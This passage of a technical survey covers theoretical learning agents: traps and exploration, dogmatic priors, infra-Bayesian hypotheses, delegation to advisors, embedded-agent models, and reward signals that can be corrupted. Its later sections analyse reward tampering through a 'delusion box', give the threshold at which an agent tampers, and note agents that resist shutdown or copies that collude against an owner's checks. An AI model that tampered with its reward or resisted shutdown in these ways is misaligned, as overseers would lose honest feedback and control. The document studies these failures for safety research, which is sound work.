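The proof assumes realizability, which here means that each machine pays out from one fixed distribution. It also assumes that a bad play reduces the payout only in that round. The second assumption doesn't need to be stated, because nothing in the model carries over from one round to the next. In richer models, an action can lead to a trap, a state from which the agent can never regain its earlier prospects.

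### Two levers

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which no algorithm can guarantee a good outcome. A machine has two levers. One gives a reward of 1 at every pull, and the other destroys the machine, after which the reward is always 0. The left lever destroys the machine in one possible world and the right lever does in another, and an algorithm cannot tell which world it is in before pulling a lever.

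Any policy pulls the left lever first with some probability p. Its expected regret is at least pN in the world where the left lever is fatal and at least (1 − p)N in the other. These bounds add up to N, so the regret is at least N/2 in one of the worlds, and the average regret per pull never goes to zero there. The slot-machine algorithm learns by trying every lever, but here the pull that identifies the fatal lever also ends the game. Adding a third lever that safely pays 0.5 doesn't help, because pulling only that one gives a regret of N/2 in both worlds.

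Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, as in the "easy environment" that Everitt and colleagues required, or by dividing time into episodes. In the episodic approach, either the environment resets after each episode, or the theorem's guarantee covers only the mistakes made within each episode and takes earlier ones as given. If earlier mistakes are taken as given, a cleaning robot that falls down the stairs in episode 3 is compared from episode 4 onwards with the best policy for a broken robot. Kosoy points out that algorithms with this sort of guarantee, over sufficiently general classes of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter. That is harmless in a simulator, but not when the algorithm controls a spacecraft or performs surgery.

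### Agents that must try everything

Asymptotic optimality is more lenient than low regret. An agent meets the strong version if, in every computable environment, it eventually acts as well as any policy could from its current position. The robot at the bottom of the stairs meets this standard, because no policy would do better from there.

Even this standard is dangerous, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Their only assumption about the true environment, called "No Heaven", is that it never offers near-maximal rewards for ever. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. An event is inaccessible if the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about with more than some fixed probability.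 If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, since a capable agent in the real world nearly always has some means of destroying itself.

Suppose the robot passes the top of the stairs every day, but rolls down them only finitely many times. A second world could match the real one until the robot rolls down once more, and then give the maximum reward forever. A program can describe this world, so it belongs to the class. A robot that never rolls down again has the same experiences in both worlds, but in the second it misses the best possible outcome every day, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every computable course of action infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If each trip down the stairs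 has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 500 trips is below 0.7%, and that chance goes to zero as the trips continue.

The same argument applies to a flood or a fire that the robot could cause, because the theorem covers any event. The proof depends on requiring good performance in every computable environment, including those where a disaster leads to paradise. It no longer applies if the designer excludes such environments, but the designer then has to know which ones are safe to exclude. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous.

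AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified Bayesian agent that has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 after that, and the agent assigns a 50% probability to the date never coming. Trying the second action at the start is worth 0.5875 on average, against 0.5 for ignoring it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward drops to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent never tries it again. Given their theorem, Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable.

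### What the prior decides

An agent that stops exploring keeps any untested belief that an action is dangerous, as the robot that never jumped off the cliff did. These beliefs come from its prior, the weights it gives to environments at the start. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, shows how much can depend on those weights.

For any computable policy, such as "stay in the bathroom", where the cleaning robot earns 0.2 a move, there is an environment that behaves like AIXI's usual mixture as long as the robot follows the policy and pays 0 forever once it deviates. Suppose this "hell" environment gets weight 1/2 and the usual mixture gets weight ε/2, where ε is a small number. The result is still a universal prior, because every environment on AIXI's list keeps some positive weight. While the robot stays in the bathroom, the two components predict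 the same percepts, so nothing it sees can change their relative weight. If ε is 0.01, the robot remains about 99% sure that it will earn 0 forever if it leaves. Leaving is therefore worth at most 0.0099 a move, less than the 0.2 it earns by staying, so it stays in the bathroom.

Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. They prove that AIXI with such a prior follows the chosen policy for as long as the policy's expected reward stays above ε. The theorem that AIXI collects the most reward on average, with worlds weighted by its own prior, holds for this robot too. Changing the universal computer can add only a bounded amount of error for a predictor, but they show that no such bound holds for an agent that acts.

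They also examine Pareto optimality, which Hutter had proved for AIXI. A policy is Pareto optimal if no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal. For any rival, there is an environment that leads both policies to the point where they first choose different actions, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the original's choice and 0 forever for the rival's.

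The dogmatic prior is contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that the universal computers behind such priors are unnatural. But they found no satisfactory definition of a natural universal computer. A definition could require that the computer and some reference machine can simulate each other with short programs, but it would then have to specify which reference machines are natural.

The known remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. Thompson sampling agents meet a weaker, averaged form of asymptotic optimality, for which Cohen and colleagues prove nearly the same result about destruction. A dogmatic fear of hell would also keep a robot away from anvils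 that could destroy it. A designer has to either give the agent correct fears at the start or let it explore to learn which fears are justified, and in a world with traps, exploring may destroy it.

### A world larger than the learner

Realizability fails because a learner is a small part of the world, so it cannot hold a complete description of the world among its hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, observe that an exact state-by-state model of the physical world would be astronomically large, and that computing it would far exceed the agent's resources. Realizability is even harder to satisfy when the world contains other agents, as with the two AIXI agents that cannot model each other. In general, as Kosoy and Pathak (2026) explain in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, a strategy that does well against every strategy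 in some class may not belong to that class. Finding a general and natural class that contains its own best learners is known as the grain of truth problem, and it remains open.

A learner with slightly wrong hypotheses can make predictions that are more than slightly wrong. In an interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy imagines a learner that sees one bit a day. The even-numbered bits follow a rule that it could learn, and the odd-numbered bits follow one that none of its hypotheses describes. The odd bits can prevent the learner from predicting the even ones correctly.

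Suppose that the robot checks every morning whether the kitchen floor is dirty, and every evening whether shoes block the hall. The floor is dirty on 60% of mornings. Shoes block the hall on 90% of evenings, in some pattern the robot can't represent. It has two hypotheses:

| | Kitchen dirty | Hall blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 60% | 50% |
| Hypothesis B | 40% | 70% |
| Truth | 60% | 90% |

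A is exactly right about the kitchen, but B is less wrong about the hall, which matters more to the odds. After 100 typical days, Bayes' rule favours B by roughly 25 million to one, so the robot is practically certain of a false figure for the kitchen, even though A's figure was correct.

One response, called agnostic learning, makes no assumptions about the environment and requires only that the learner do nearly as well as the best strategy in a given list. Kosoy and Pathak describe its limits outside the simplest settings. For slot-machine problems, regret grows with the square root of the number of strategies on the list, so the guarantee is useless for a long finite list, and there are impossibility results for infinite ones. For reinforcement learning in general, agnostic learning usually requires too much data to be practical.

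### Hypotheses that leave things open

Kosoy and Appel's alternative, infra-Bayesianism, lets a hypothesis describe part of the world and leave the rest open. It replaces the single probability distribution of an ordinary hypothesis with a closed convex set of distributions, called a credal set. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members.

Kosoy's thesis introduces the idea with a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. People typically pay less for a $100 bet on the second urn than on the first, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability of red explains this, because the red and black bets on the second urn would then be worth $100 in total, so they couldn't both be worth less than $50. If the probability of red in the second urn can instead be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and each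 bet is valued by its worst case, a bet on either colour is worth $40, while a bet on the first urn is worth $50.

To learn in this way, an agent needs several such hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set to every action. An action's value under a hypothesis is its expected reward under the worst distribution in its set, and V* becomes the value of the best action under the true hypothesis. In every round the agent picks an action, and an imaginary adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows, possibly based on everything that has happened so far. Regret is the amount by which the agent's total reward over N rounds falls short of N · V*.

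The robot's two hypotheses can now leave the hall unspecified and differ only on whether the kitchen is dirty 60% or 40% of the time. The shoes fit both equally well, so they no longer distort the comparison. After 100 typical days, the kitchen data alone favour the right hypothesis by about 3,300 to one.

The guarantee now requires only a true hypothesis, meaning one that allows everything the world does, rather than an exact match. Several hypotheses may be true at once, and Appel and Kosoy note that a learner with low regret on all of them will average at least about as much reward as the most favourable one guarantees.

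When an agent updates on an observation, the worst-case distribution may change, and the agent could then abandon a plan it had good reason to make. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains the rule that prevents this. When an observation rules out part of a distribution, the agent keeps the expected reward from that part as a fixed sum and adds it to the distribution's future value. If every set contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

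### The regret bounds

Kosoy's thesis proves a regret bound that grows as √N, apart from logarithmic factors, for a family of problems in which the credal sets depend on the action in a regular, roughly linear way. Her main example is a city that sets its traffic lights every day. Residents of one district drive to the beach or the cinema. The average total number of trips is fixed but unknown, and each hypothesis specifies a value for it. The hypotheses leave open the split between beach and cinema, which may depend on the weather, the films showing and the traffic lights. The algorithm comes to do almost as well as the light settings that work best under the worst possible split. Kosoy acknowledges that this is a weaker notion of regret, because it compares the learner with the best guaranteed reward rather than with the best response to what the drivers actually did.

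Appel and Kosoy extended the theory in 2025 to reinforcement learning in episodes. For T episodes of length H, with S states and A actions, their regret bound is of order H√(S³AT), again ignoring logarithmic factors. The earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), so for a million episodes the factor that depends on T falls from 10,000 to 1,000. They left open whether an efficient algorithm exists.

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case of infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning without states, where each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome. The algorithm's regret over T rounds grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. They also showed that several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them unless P = NP. In the same year, Aryal and colleagues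 built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, also for problems without states. In an environment where some of the uncertainty had no probabilities attached, its worst-case regret was lower than that of classical agents.

The theory still needs a weaker form of realizability, in which at least one hypothesis must be true. A vaguer hypothesis is more likely to be true but guarantees less reward. "Anything may happen" is certainly true, and its V* is the lowest possible reward. How useful the guarantee is in a real flat depends on whether somebody can write hypotheses that are broad enough to be true and specific enough to be useful. The theorems take the list of hypotheses as given.

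None of these bounds deals with traps, because they cover only separate rounds or episodes that start afresh. The worst-case rule doesn't protect the machine with two levers either. If a hypothesis leaves open which lever is fatal, each lever has a worst-case value of 0, so a machine that destroys itself on the first pull has no regret.

### Learning from an advisor who avoids traps

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the missing information about the levers comes from an advisor. In each round, the agent either acts or delegates. When it delegates, the advisor chooses the action, and the agent sees the choice and its result.

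The advisor has to satisfy two conditions in every state, and Kosoy calls an advisor who does so ε-sane:

- The advisor must never take an action that lowers the best long-run value still attainable. This means that the advisor never enters a trap, not even with a tiny probability.
- The advisor must take some long-run optimal action with probability greater than ε, which can be small.

Where there are no traps, even an advisor who acts at random qualifies. The second condition rules out an advisor who always stays in the hall. Such an advisor would be safe but would never show the robot that the kitchen is safe too.

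The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's habits. It repeatedly draws one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis over a stretch of time. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it still considers possible. If the advisor might take that action under all of them, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. In the example with two levers, the agent delegates in the first round, because for each lever there is a hypothesis under which the advisor would never pull it. The advisor pulls the right lever. Only one hypothesis allows this, so the agent now knows which lever is fatal and never has to delegate again.

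In Kosoy's theorem, if the planning horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on average regret falls tenfold and the number of delegations grows only about tenfold. Average regret therefore goes to zero as the horizon grows, even in environments with traps, which the two-lever example showed to be impossible without help. The agent discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, and it may occasionally discard the true one, so the theorem does not guarantee that it will never enter a trap.

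The guarantee still assumes realizability in its strong form, because one hypothesis on the list must describe both the environment and the advisor correctly. The list also has to be short, since multiplying the number of hypotheses by 100 raises the regret bound at least a thousandfold. And the guarantee now depends on a reliable advisor, one who literally never takes a dangerous action. Suppose that wiping a live socket with a wet cloth destroys the robot one time in ten, and that the owner, acting as advisor, carelessly does it once and nothing happens. The robot then rules out every hypothesis in which wiping the socket is dangerous, because in all of them the advisor never does it. It wipes the socket every day, and after 50 days its chance of having survived is about 0.5%.

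Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that requires less of its human mentor, who need not be an expert or ever choose the best action. Mentee explores only by letting the mentor act, and it does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. It considers all computable environments, but the mentor's policy must be among the policies it considers.

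The designer still has to trust the mentor not to cause the harm in question, but the mentor doesn't have to recognise it. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person may never carry out some very dangerous sequence of actions just because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might fail to see the danger if a machine proposed it. This is a reason to prefer a mentor who acts to a supervisor who vetoes. Once Mentee stops deferring, however, it acts on its own beliefs, and a guarantee about its behaviour in the limit doesn't bound the damage it does along the way.

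## Models that place the agent inside its world

To apply AIXI's theorems to a physical machine, a designer has to add a premise about the machine's processor by hand. Several researchers have instead tried to build models in which the agent is part of the world from the start. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, survey what such a model would have to handle and sort the difficulties into four groups:

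- Decision theory. A designer can give an agent outside the world a function from its actions to their outcomes. An agent inside the world is one of the things that function would have to describe, so it is unclear what "if I acted differently" means.
- World models. The agent's model of the world has to fit inside the agent, which is smaller than the world.
- Delegation. An agent that can change needs a reason to trust its later versions and the successors it builds.
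- Subsystems. An agent consists of parts, and the parts can work at cross purposes.

The attempts that follow mostly concern the first two groups, and none of them deals with the last.

### Joint AIXI

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that read actions and print percepts. The most direct way to place the agent inside its world is to have these programs print both. Wyeth and Hutter study the resulting agent, which they call joint AIXI. Each of its hypotheses generates the whole history, including the agent's actions, so the agent's behaviour follows the same rules as everything else. To predict the next percept, joint AIXI conditions its mixture on the history so far and the action it is considering.

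In Joint AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight when it predicts the agent's own action. Suppose the cleaning robot has two equally likely hypotheses. In a sound flat, every room gives a reward of 0.8 and robots like this one go out on the balcony 10% of the time. In a faulty flat, every room gives a reward of 0.2 and such robots go out 90% of the time. Going out changes nothing under either hypothesis, so AIXI would value both choices at 0.5. Joint AIXI treats the choice as evidence about which flat the robot is in. Going out makes the faulty flat 90% likely and has a value of 0.26, while staying in has a value of 0.74. This way of choosing is called evidential decision theory.

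Joint AIXI can also fail to learn a very simple environment. Suppose the actions are 0 and 1 and each percept copies the last action. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture assigns to the correct percepts goes to 0. AIXI's mixture includes a program that copies each action, so the probability it assigns to the correct percepts never drops below a fixed positive number.

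The proof uses an earlier theorem about bit sequences in which every even bit repeats the odd bit before it. The standard universal mixture's predictions of these even bits can fail to converge to certainty. If the mixture is normalised by Solomonoff's method, which excludes programs that produce no further output, its predictions of the even bits converge to certainty on every such sequence. The original mixture's probability that the lamp won't match the switch therefore goes to zero. In the limit, any probability it doesn't assign to the right percept is assigned to receiving no further percept, which Martin and colleagues interpret as death.

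Roughly, a program that prints the actions so far and then stops gets credit in joint AIXI for predicting those actions. The copying rule gets this credit only if it also predicts the actions. Someone could therefore sustain the prediction of silence by choosing actions that suit the programs that stop. In ordinary AIXI, no program gets credit for predicting actions.

The proof needs an adversarial sequence of actions. Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so its actions come from outside its hypothesis class. Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to guarantee anything about those actions, so they considered the worst case. The harmful sequence cannot be computable, and joint AIXI, choosing by its own formula, may never produce it. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for all action sequences, but leaves open whether the agent itself ever fails.

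Wyeth and Hutter show that, with normalisation, the predictions converge to the truth whatever the actions are, provided the environment is deterministic and never stops sending percepts. They doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open, as is how fast joint AIXI learns when it picks its own actions. A drawback of normalisation is that the mixture never predicts that percepts will stop.

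Joint AIXI also keeps AIXI's max operators, so it plans as if it will pick the best action at every later step, even if its hypotheses predict that a burst pipe will scramble its choices.

### Agents among their own hypotheses

The adversary would be unnecessary if the agent's list of hypotheses included the agent's own behaviour. Adding hypotheses to the list runs into the grain of truth problem, because the best learner for the longer list is usually not on that list either.

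Reflective oracles avoid this problem. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle, of the form "does this program print 1 with probability greater than p?" It must answer correctly if the probability is above or below p, but may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. Suppose a program asks whether it will print 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite of the answer. A fixed answer of yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

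In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to build a class of strategies that contains the best strategies for Bayesian agents who are unsure which strategies in the class the other players are using. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) corrects and extends the proof, using a class that has this property and contains every computable strategy. If these Bayesian agents repeatedly play a game whose rules they know, their play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by changing strategy alone. If the players don't know the rules, their play still converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium when they use Thompson sampling. An AIXI agent built this way can have a true hypothesis about a world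 that contains another AIXI agent.

The oracle in these proofs is limit-computable, meaning a program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, though nobody can tell when they have settled. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this is better than any result proved for ordinary AIXI, and they consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underrated approach.

The new assumptions are that all agents share one oracle and that computation takes no time. The second assumption conflicts with Demski and Garrabrant's requirement that the model fit inside the agent. Wyeth and Hutter call it a serious limitation because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself. For example, a faster processor would be useless to an agent that already computes instantly. The assumption may also explain why Kosoy and Pathak still count the grain of truth problem as open.

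Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the later max operators with predictions of its own behaviour. It maximises only over the next action, and it is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment.

An agent's decision can change when it predicts its own errors. With twenty moves left, the cleaning robot checked the bathroom because that was worth 16.32, against 16 for staying in the kitchen. Suppose its record shows that it picks the better room only nine times in ten and the worse one otherwise. It should then expect 0.788 a move after the visit instead of 0.84. That makes the visit worth about 15.3, so the robot should stay in the kitchen.

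Self-AIXI requires its class of policies to include an optimal one, which is a realizability assumption about the agent itself. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a class that meets this condition. Self-AIXI also assumes that the agent and the environment are independent, so learning about one gives no information about the other. This assumption keeps part of the boundary between agent and environment, and it is false for a robot whose processor is in the flat.

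### Similar agents in one universe

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* drops the independence assumption. Its agents hold beliefs about whole universes, each of which specifies the agent's behaviour and everything around it, including other agents. Like joint AIXI, these agents update on their own actions, but reflective oracles ensure that their hypotheses include their own behaviour, so no adversary has to choose the actions.

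The independence assumption matters most when agents resemble each other. Two unrelated agents of 1,000 bits each take about 2,000 bits to describe, while two copies of one agent take little more than 1,000. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore favours universes with similar agents. The paper proves that, under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

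Suppose two cleaning robots of the same model share a stairwell. If both clean it, each earns 0.6, and if neither does, each earns 0.2. If only one cleans, it earns 0 and the other earns 1. Each robot earns more by not cleaning, whatever the other does, so classical game theory recommends that neither clean. Now suppose a robot assigns probability p to its twin making the same choice. Cleaning then has an expected payoff of 0.6p and not cleaning has an expected payoff of 1 − 0.8p, so the robot cleans if p is above about 0.71.

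Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether this is rational. Causal decision theorists argue that one robot's choice doesn't influence the other's, so the correlation is no reason to clean. The paper adopts evidential decision theory and defines new equilibria to match. It proves that agents whose hypotheses include the true universe converge to what it calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best one given its own beliefs about itself and the others.

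The result is weaker because the equilibrium is only subjective. A robot that always cleans never finds out whether its twin would stop if it stopped. Its belief that the twin would stop can be false and still sustain the equilibrium, just as an agent that never tests its fear of the cliff never loses it. The owner may also not want the copies to cooperate, for example if one copy's job is to report the other's mistakes. And because the construction depends on reflective oracles, it assumes unlimited computation.

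### The agent as bits on a tape

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, make a more radical change in two stages. In the first, the environment can overwrite the agent's code and memory. At each time step, the agent proposes its next policy, and the environment decides which policy it actually gets. A separate computer with unlimited computing power still runs the code. In the second stage, the environment runs the code itself. The agent is now a string of bits on one of the environment's tapes, and it gets only as much computation as the environment gives it.

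Write π_t for the contents of the agent's tape at step t, ρ for the probabilities with which the environment changes those contents, u for the designers' utility function, and γ_t for the weight given to step t. The value of a history is

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

The best agent is the initial string π_1, of at most l bits, with the highest value. The formula for this agent, unlike AIXI's, has no max operators inside the sum, because the programmers make only one choice, the first string, and physics governs everything after that. The model needs no special symbol for death, because a falling anvil is another way ρ can change the tape.

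Orseau and Ring give an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and a pattern inside the square is its "heart". Utility is 1 for as long as the heart survives. Gliders, small moving patterns, may come in from outside and destroy it, so the best initial square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average.

The paper proves very little. One result is that, once the environment can read the agent's code, no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments. For any agent, there is an environment that recognises it and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent a reward of 1. Wyeth and Hutter think the model may capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy says the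 approach had problems and "did not really take off".

Orseau and Ring acknowledge that people know too little about ρ, the universe they live in, to solve the equation. They also concede that after the first step π_t may be only a window onto part of the environment, so the model doesn't specify which bits are the agent. The pattern that counts as the agent's heart may move far from where the programmers put it.

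The old boundary between agent and world also remains in a subtler way. Orseau and Ring say their framework avoids the problem of an agent that must reason about itself, because it computes the value of each string and selects the best. But nothing inside the world does this computing, and the programmers who would have to do it are part of the world too. The problem returns when an agent tries to reason about its own later versions. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) presents work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showing that, in one model based on formal logic, a naive approach lets such an agent put off an important task forever.

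*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) keeps the idea that the environment computes the agent. Its environment is a universal computer that simulates the agent and serves as the reference machine for measuring how complex the agent's behaviour is. This definition settles which universal computer to use, a choice that Leike and Hutter could find no natural way to make. But it is of little practical help to an agent that doesn't yet know which environment it is in.

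### Which computations the universe runs

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in 2021, is motivated by a different problem with the boundary between agent and world. Physicists describe the world in terms of fields or particles, but a Cartesian agent's hypotheses have to predict its observations, such as camera pixels. Each hypothesis therefore needs "bridge rules" that translate the physics into observations, and these rules can take longer to describe than the physics itself.

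A Cartesian agent's hypotheses are about its own inputs, which distorts its sense of what is simple. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy imagines somebody throwing a towel over an AI's camera. The hypothesis that the laws of physics change when every pixel goes black takes very few extra bits to state in terms of pixels, so a Cartesian agent has to take it seriously. Stating the same hypothesis in terms of physics would require a long definition of that particular camera.

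In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a hypothesis is a joint belief about the state of the physical universe and the outputs of programs, and, as in the rest of infra-Bayesianism, it can leave some matters open. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places in the universe where that code is running. If the agent is a robot, for example, a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room if, under that hypothesis, the universe runs the robot's program with "red room" as input.

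Kosoy and Appel define what it means for the universe to run a program by comparing what would happen if the program's output were different. Suppose the wall would end up scratched with probability 0.9 if the robot's program answered "left" on seeing the red room, and with probability 0.3 if it answered "right". Physics then depends on the answer, so the universe is probably running the program. The two forecasts overlap by 0.4, so the probability that the universe is not running it is at most 0.4. If the forecasts were identical, there would be no evidence that the universe was running the program. The bridge transform is the operation that turns a hypothesis into beliefs about which programs are running.

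Kosoy and Appel mainly prove that the transform is well behaved. It exists for every hypothesis in their finite setting, and applying it a second time adds no information. They also show that translating an ordinary problem with a Cartesian boundary into the new framework preserves every policy's expected loss, provided the agent cannot simulate itself in situations that never happen. They prove no regret bounds. Kosoy told Filan that a simple bound should be provable if some experiment reveals which universe the agent is in with almost no loss. That condition excludes the machine with two levers, where the only informative experiment may be fatal.

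Some of the new assumptions replace guarantees that the boundary used to provide. The agent has fixed finite lists of actions and observations, a fixed time horizon, and access to a computer for running programs. When it evaluates a policy, it takes responsibility only for choices that follow from genuine memories and from correct answers by that computer. Kosoy explains that without this restriction the agent could never learn, because any memory might have been produced by someone simulating it. But the restriction also leaves corrupted memories out of the evaluation, though they are a risk for an embedded agent. Kosoy and Appel call this part of their definition tentative.

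The bridge transform puts an odd limit on what the agent can want. The transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a finer description of the physics might show that it is. An agent that plans for the worst case therefore cannot usefully prefer that a program not run. Its losses must obey the monotonicity principle, so running more programs can never make things worse by its standards. Such an agent cannot regard a universe full of suffering as worse than an empty one. If it cares only about its own experience, death must be the worst outcome, whatever rewards its designers choose. Subtracting a constant from every reward can make death attractive to AIXI, but no such adjustment is possible here. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down.

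They argue that the harm might be limited in practice, because an AI that had learned its user's preferences in this form would go wrong mainly when choosing between the destruction of everything and something even worse. But they list the monotonicity principle as the framework's most objectionable feature. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that the problem isn't specific to physicalism, because worst-case planning leads to the same principle without it, given some reasonable extra assumptions.

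In 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proposed a replacement for the bridge transform that starts from the possibilities in which the universe runs as little as the hypothesis allows. This lets agents prefer that some programs not run. Kosoy and Appel had considered much the same step in 2021 but rejected it because it breaks the rule that a more detailed description of the physics can only sharpen beliefs about which programs are running. They expected an agent without that rule to have trouble learning.

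## Reward signals that cannot be tampered with

Models that place the agent inside its world drop many assumptions at once, and few theorems still hold in them. A smaller change keeps the boundary between agent and environment but allows the reward signal to be corrupted before it reaches the agent. Theorists have proved much more in this setting, both about how badly an agent can do and about what would help it.

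### Reward as a function of the state

The usual model of learning from reward is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R that assigns a number to each state. The agent's actions can change the state but never R, so in the flat, R(kitchen) stays at 0.8 whatever the agent does.

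Adding states such as "in the bathroom with tape over the sensor" doesn't fix this, because R assigns each state only one number and this state needs two, the sensor's reading and the reward the owner wants. If the modeller enters the sensor's reading, say 1, every optimal robot goes to the bathroom and tapes over its sensor. If the modeller enters the reward the owner wants, 0.2, the robot has no reason to use the tape, but the model then delivers the correct reward through a covered sensor, which couldn't happen with a real robot.

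### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau let the agent alter what it observes. They split the environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box", a device that every observation passes through on its way to the agent. Each action has two parts: a move in the inner environment and a program for the box. The program can replace any observation, including the reward, with any other. The initial program leaves every observation unchanged.

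An agent that maximises observed reward and knows the box exists will set it to show a reward of 1 forever. This is reward tampering, also called wireheading. Ring and Orseau's argument covers an agent that is unsure whether the box exists. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone.

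- If it tries to use the box, it gets 1 a step if the box exists and at worst 0 if not, so this is worth at least P.
- If it leaves the box alone, it gets $\bar r$ a step if the box exists and at most 1 if not, so this is worth at most $P\bar r + (1 - P)$.

The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when $P > P\bar r + 1 - P$, which rearranges to

$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

A cleaning robot that averages a reward of 0.8 per step in the kitchen tampers once it is about 83% sure that the box exists, and one that averages 0.2 tampers at about 56%. The bound favours honest behaviour because it allows for a reward of 1 per step in a world without a box. If the kitchen gives 0.8 whether or not the box exists, the robot tampers once it is more than 80% sure that it does.

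The argument works only if P rises that high. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough, but AIXI can stop exploring while it still thinks a promising action is probably useless. So they have not proved that AIXI would find the box, and they present their results as "statements" with "arguments" instead of theorems with proofs. The inequality does establish that no amount of extra intelligence protects an agent whose goal is the reading itself, because better learning only makes P more accurate.

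Changing the goal does not always help. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent seeking some goal defined by its observations will use the box to produce those observations, and that an agent rewarded for correct predictions will use it to make its observations predictable. The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge, because it looks for observations that rule out as many of its hypotheses as possible, and it learns nothing about the inner environment from a program it wrote itself. Their argument for this exception covers an agent that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

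They then let the environment overwrite the agent's code as well. In a simplified case with only two possible programs, a reward-seeking agent that has the box gets the maximum reward as long as its code is intact. It therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

### Caring about the world instead of the reading

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes that an agent first infer a model of its environment and then compute its utility from that model. Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs. He can neither see nor hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he wants them to be well whatever he observes. An agent with such a goal would avoid the delusion box, because the box would spoil the model it needs to look after the dogs.

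The designer must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so Hibbard suggests giving the agent specifications, such as a person's name, description and photographs, which it later matches to something in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. He acknowledges that this cannot work in every environment but expects it to work in the physical world, and he supports it with two worked examples instead of a general proof. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he adds that the agent needs an accurate model, but that an agent without one has simpler problems, like those of a person who shoots himself because he mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

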